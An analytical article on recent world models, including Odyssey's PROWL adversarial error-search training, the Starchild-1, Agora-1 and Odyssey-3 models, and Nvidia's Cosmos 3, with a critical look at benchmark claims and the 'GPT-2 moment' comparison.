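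Training inside a learned model can still succeed. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap present Dreamer 4, an agent that practised inside its world model and then obtained diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps. It learned only from existing recordings. Odyssey's *The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience* cites another method, Imagined Autocurricula, which trained an agent on short imagined episodes, then on longer, harder ones. The agent could then handle game levels it had never seen. Both agents played games with fixed controls, so their success doesn't show that an agent could learn in a model like Pro, which accepts any subject and any sentence as input.

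### Rewarding an agent for finding the errors

Odyssey's PROWL project, from May 2026, makes use of this exploitation by having an agent look for the world model's errors and then training the model on them. In *Introducing PROWL*, Hawke (2026) acknowledges that even the best world models have imperfect physics and don't always follow the specified action.

In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), most of them at Odyssey, started with the same small version of Wan 2.1 as many of the open systems described earlier and trained it on recordings of people looking for caves in Minecraft. The model receives the player's key presses and camera movements as short pieces of text and generates 0.6 seconds of video at a time.

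The agent starts as a copy of VPT, a policy that had already learned to play Minecraft. It plays in the real game while the program records the video and the actions. The world model then receives the opening of the recording and the same actions, and predicts the rest. The program compares the prediction with the recording, rewards the agent for large errors, and stores the recordings in a buffer that gives priority to the most useful ones. Each recording τ has the score

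score(τ) = z(regret) + λ · z(motion error) + Δregret.

Regret is the typical difference between the predicted and real latents. The motion error measures how wrong the pixels' movement is from frame to frame, so it is high when a model draws a convincing landscape but turns the camera too late. The function z expresses each error as the number of standard deviations above the buffer's average, and λ sets the weight of the motion error. Δregret is the change in regret since the last check, so recordings that the model has learned to predict lose priority.

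The world model and the agent have opposing objectives. With L for the world model's usual training error, the program adjusts the world model to minimise

(1 − r) · E[L on human play] + r · E[L on the buffer], with r = 0.5,

and the agent to maximise

E[score(τ)] − c · E[KL(π ‖ π_VPT)].

The KL term measures how far the agent's choices have moved from those of the original VPT policy. If VPT turns the camera sharply 5 percent of the time, an agent that does so 10 percent of the time has a KL of about 0.02, and one that does so half the time has a KL of 0.83, a penalty 40 times as large. The agent can play somewhat unusually with little penalty, but very strange behaviour has to produce much larger errors to outweigh the penalty.

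If the penalty is too weak, the agent can produce large errors that teach the model little about the game. At c = 0.5, it learned to do this by whipping the camera around at about twice the speed of the other agents. In the talk that Air Street Press summarised, Hawke described an agent without this "leash" sitting on the spot and spinning. At c = 1 and above, the agents kept playing recognisably and still found errors.

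Güzel and colleagues compared PROWL with two baselines. The first is the world model before the second phase of training. The second went through that phase with the same amount of computation, but its recordings came from the unchanged VPT policy, which wasn't looking for errors. The difference between the second baseline and PROWL measures the effect of searching for errors. In the table, lower is better, and the last column was calculated from unrounded results.

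| Test | Measure | Before | Ordinary play | PROWL | Gain from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clips from three new tasks | Regret | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.629 | 2.5% |
| The same clips | Motion error | 28.2 | 25.6 | 24.6 | 3.9% |
| Hardest tenth of those clips | Regret | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.903 | 1.6% |
| Hardest tenth of those clips | Motion error | 37.1 | 31.6 | 29.4 | 6.9% |
| Failures found by other PROWL agents | Regret | 0.826 | 0.727 | 0.685 | 5.8% |
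| Frame 200 of a 10.8-second rollout | Visual difference | 0.743 | 0.745 | 0.695 | 6.7% |

PROWL does best in every row, but further training on ordinary play would have produced much of the improvement. In the new tasks, which include building a waterfall and a village house, such training accounts for nearly three quarters of the drop in motion error. On the hardest clips, PROWL's advantage over ordinary play widens for motion error but shrinks from 2.5 to 1.6 percent for regret, although Güzel and colleagues write that it widens.

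The agents also found 27 combinations of actions that appeared in neither the human recordings nor ordinary VPT play. On these, PROWL's motion error was 9.1 percent lower than the ordinary-play baseline's. This test favours PROWL because the combinations came from its own searches.

The gains are small enough for chance to matter. The team tried six settings, ran each one once, and used a different setting for the last two rows of the table than for the first four. The long rollouts covered only 30 clips. The team also didn't train a new agent inside the improved model, so the study doesn't show that the better predictions produce better agents.

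PROWL can find errors only because the real game provides the correct outcome for every action. A painting that catches fire on request has no such reference, so the method wouldn't work for much of what people do with Pro. For a robot, each comparison requires a run on a real machine, or at least in a trusted simulator, which makes the search slower and more expensive.

### A model with sound and a model with an explicit state

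Two models that Odyssey released a few days after PROWL address other shortcomings of Pro. *Introducing Starchild-1* (Cameron, 2026) describes a model that generates synchronised sound and video in real time while responding to text, speech and actions. Sound can reveal events that the camera misses, such as a tap running in the next room. Sound also matters for the tutor Cameron imagined in *The Dawn of a World Simulator*, who would explain a subject and stop when the student interrupts.

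Sound and video are hard to combine because they change at different speeds. One frame of video lasts about half as long as a phoneme, the smallest unit of speech. Errors in one can also destabilise the other. If the model closes a speaker's mouth too early, the next sound has to fit either the closed mouth or the unfinished word. Odyssey gave Starchild-1 a KV cache in which sound and video run on separate clocks. According to Air Street Press, the model started as Ovi, a bidirectional model, so Odyssey converted it to causal generation as it had done with Odyssey-2. Voices and scenes still drift over long rollouts, and there was no established benchmark for such models. Starchild-1 adds sound to the output, but its state remains hidden inside the network.

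Agora-1, the four-player model based on the game GoldenEye, keeps an explicit state. Cameron (2026), in *Agora-1*, explains that one network predicts how the state of the game changes and another draws it. In outline, with s for the state, aᵢ for the action of player i and xᵢ for that player's picture, the model samples from

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) and then p(xᵢ | sₜ₊₁) for each player.

The state includes each player's health and position. If two players lose sight of each other, both remain in the state, so the model doesn't have to infer them from earlier frames. Cameron says that developers can also edit the state directly, and that this allows Agora-1 to generate new levels. With the same access, which Pro doesn't offer, a training program could save a situation, return to it many times, and calculate rewards from a player's health instead of judging them from the picture.

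Odyssey could train the state network only because the game keeps an internal record of everything that happens. A video of a kitchen doesn't include a record of each object's position, weight or speed. Cameron acknowledges that Agora-1's state is still relatively simple, but sees no fundamental limit to its size. It is still unclear where the data for a larger state would come from outside games.

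Nvidia has a more conservative solution, which O’Shei (2026) describes in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*. In Sim-Transfer, a version of Cosmos 3, a conventional physics program computes the contacts between objects and the network turns the result into realistic camera images. Developers can read the simulation's state and repeat its physics, and O’Shei considers this far more reliable for testing robots than physics learned from video. But someone has to build a physical model of every scene, which is the work Cameron wants to eliminate.

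### Odyssey-3 and its evidence

Odyssey built its next model, Odyssey-3, to control machines as well as generate scenes. The model has 14 billion parameters, according to 송. The company adapts it to a robot arm, humanoid, car or drone using a few examples that show the machine's camera angles and how it can move. Cameron hopes to reduce this to one example and eventually none. Using the model as the basis for a policy makes Hawke's distinction between world models and behaviour models less clear.

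Cameron described an internal demonstration in which two robot arms were told to turn on a lamp. The lamp first had to be plugged in, so the model had the arms do that. When one gripper couldn't turn the plug the right way, it passed the plug to the other arm, and the robot then finished the job. The computation cost about 20 cents. Nobody had told the robot to do these intermediate steps, but a single successful run doesn't show how often it would succeed.

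In the main physics result, the more accurate version, Odyssey-3 Pro, scored 66.1 on Physics-IQ Verified. This benchmark from Anates Labs and Google DeepMind uses videos of real experiments with fluids, light, solid objects, magnets and heat. The model continues each video from its opening, and a program compares the continuation with the real outcome. This tests prediction better than asking another AI whether a video looks plausible. According to Popa, Odyssey says the score was the highest on the leaderboard, but it used the best of eight attempts at each task.

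Taking the best attempt can raise a score substantially. If a model's attempts average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best of eight will average about 64. The ranking is therefore fair only if the other models also had eight attempts. The score is also a poor guide to how accurate a single prediction would be when a robot uses the model. A robot could generate eight futures too, but it would have to choose one before the outcome was known.

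Odyssey also reports, from its own evaluation, that Odyssey-3 came first in three of the four categories of WorldMark, a benchmark for interactive world models. 杨 gives the scores as 77.2 for stylised first-person scenes, 79.0 for realistic third-person scenes and 76.3 for stylised third-person scenes. The fourth category is presumably realistic first-person scenes, which most resemble what a robot or car sees through its camera.

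The tests on real machines are more relevant to robotics, but there is less information about them. Odyssey drove a car on public roads in India with a policy trained on about 20 hours of driving data. That is very little for learning to drive from scratch, which suggests that the model already contained much of the necessary knowledge. To judge the policy, we would need to know how far the car drove, in what traffic, and how often a person had to take over. With tens of hours of demonstrations, the model also controlled robot arms and recovered from mistakes that weren't in the demonstrations, such as a missed grasp.

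The humanoid robot company Flexion has built policies on the model, which is some evidence of use outside Odyssey. Odyssey says these policies kept working under lighting changes that made the tested alternatives fail. Such changes often cause problems for robots that rely on cameras, and a model trained on varied video could well handle them better. But the comparison comes from Odyssey, and good performance under changing light doesn't show how accurately the model handles contact or force.

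Odyssey-3 accepts more precise actions than Pro, and the Physics-IQ Verified benchmark compares its predictions with real outcomes. Customers still need to measure the model's errors for their own machines and tasks, because the acceptable errors are very different for a drone that has to stay clear of walls and a gripper that has to hold an egg.

### Was it a "GPT-2 moment"?

The comparison with GPT-2 implies two predictions. In the launch post, Cameron expected outside developers to experiment widely with Pro and discover what world models are good for, in areas such as games, education, healthcare and companionship. He also expected larger world models to be much better, as larger language models had been.

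The post pairs GPT-2 with OpenAI's interface, but that interface opened with GPT-3, which reached developers in a way closer to Pro's. The difference affects the first prediction. People who downloaded GPT-2 could retrain it, examine its internal workings and run it with a fixed seed as often as they liked. Pro's users can't do any of these things, so their experiments are mostly limited to finding applications.

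In June 2026, Hawke still placed the field in "the GPT-2 era", meaning that the output already looks promising and the first commercial experiments are beginning, but mass adoption lies ahead. He said Odyssey's goal was to build the GPT-3 of world models. His example of an early commercial experiment was Jasper, which sold marketing text written with GPT-3, so he too draws the boundary between the two eras loosely.

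Taken literally, the comparison also implies a timetable. GPT-2 appeared in February 2019, OpenAI's API followed 16 months later, and ChatGPT came out 45 months after GPT-2. Counting from Pro's release, the equivalent products would arrive in May 2027 and October 2029. There is no strong reason to expect world models to follow this timetable, but if they did, a mass-market product would not be due yet, so the lack of one after eleven months isn't evidence against Cameron's comparison.

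Events since January only partly support the first prediction. Odyssey hasn't published how many developers use Pro or how many hours of video they generate, so outsiders can't tell how much experimentation took place. The licensing of Odyssey-3 is the clearest sign of commercial interest, but that demand comes from a small group of specialised firms and is for a different model, whereas the launch post described many developers trying out unusual ideas.

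The second prediction has been tested less. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. If the earlier estimate of about five billion parameters for Pro is right, Odyssey-3 is only about three times as large as Pro. It is also no larger than the fifteen-billion-parameter model Hawke mentioned in June, so any improvement over that model must come mainly from data, design or training. Cameron says Odyssey plans to make its models considerably larger.
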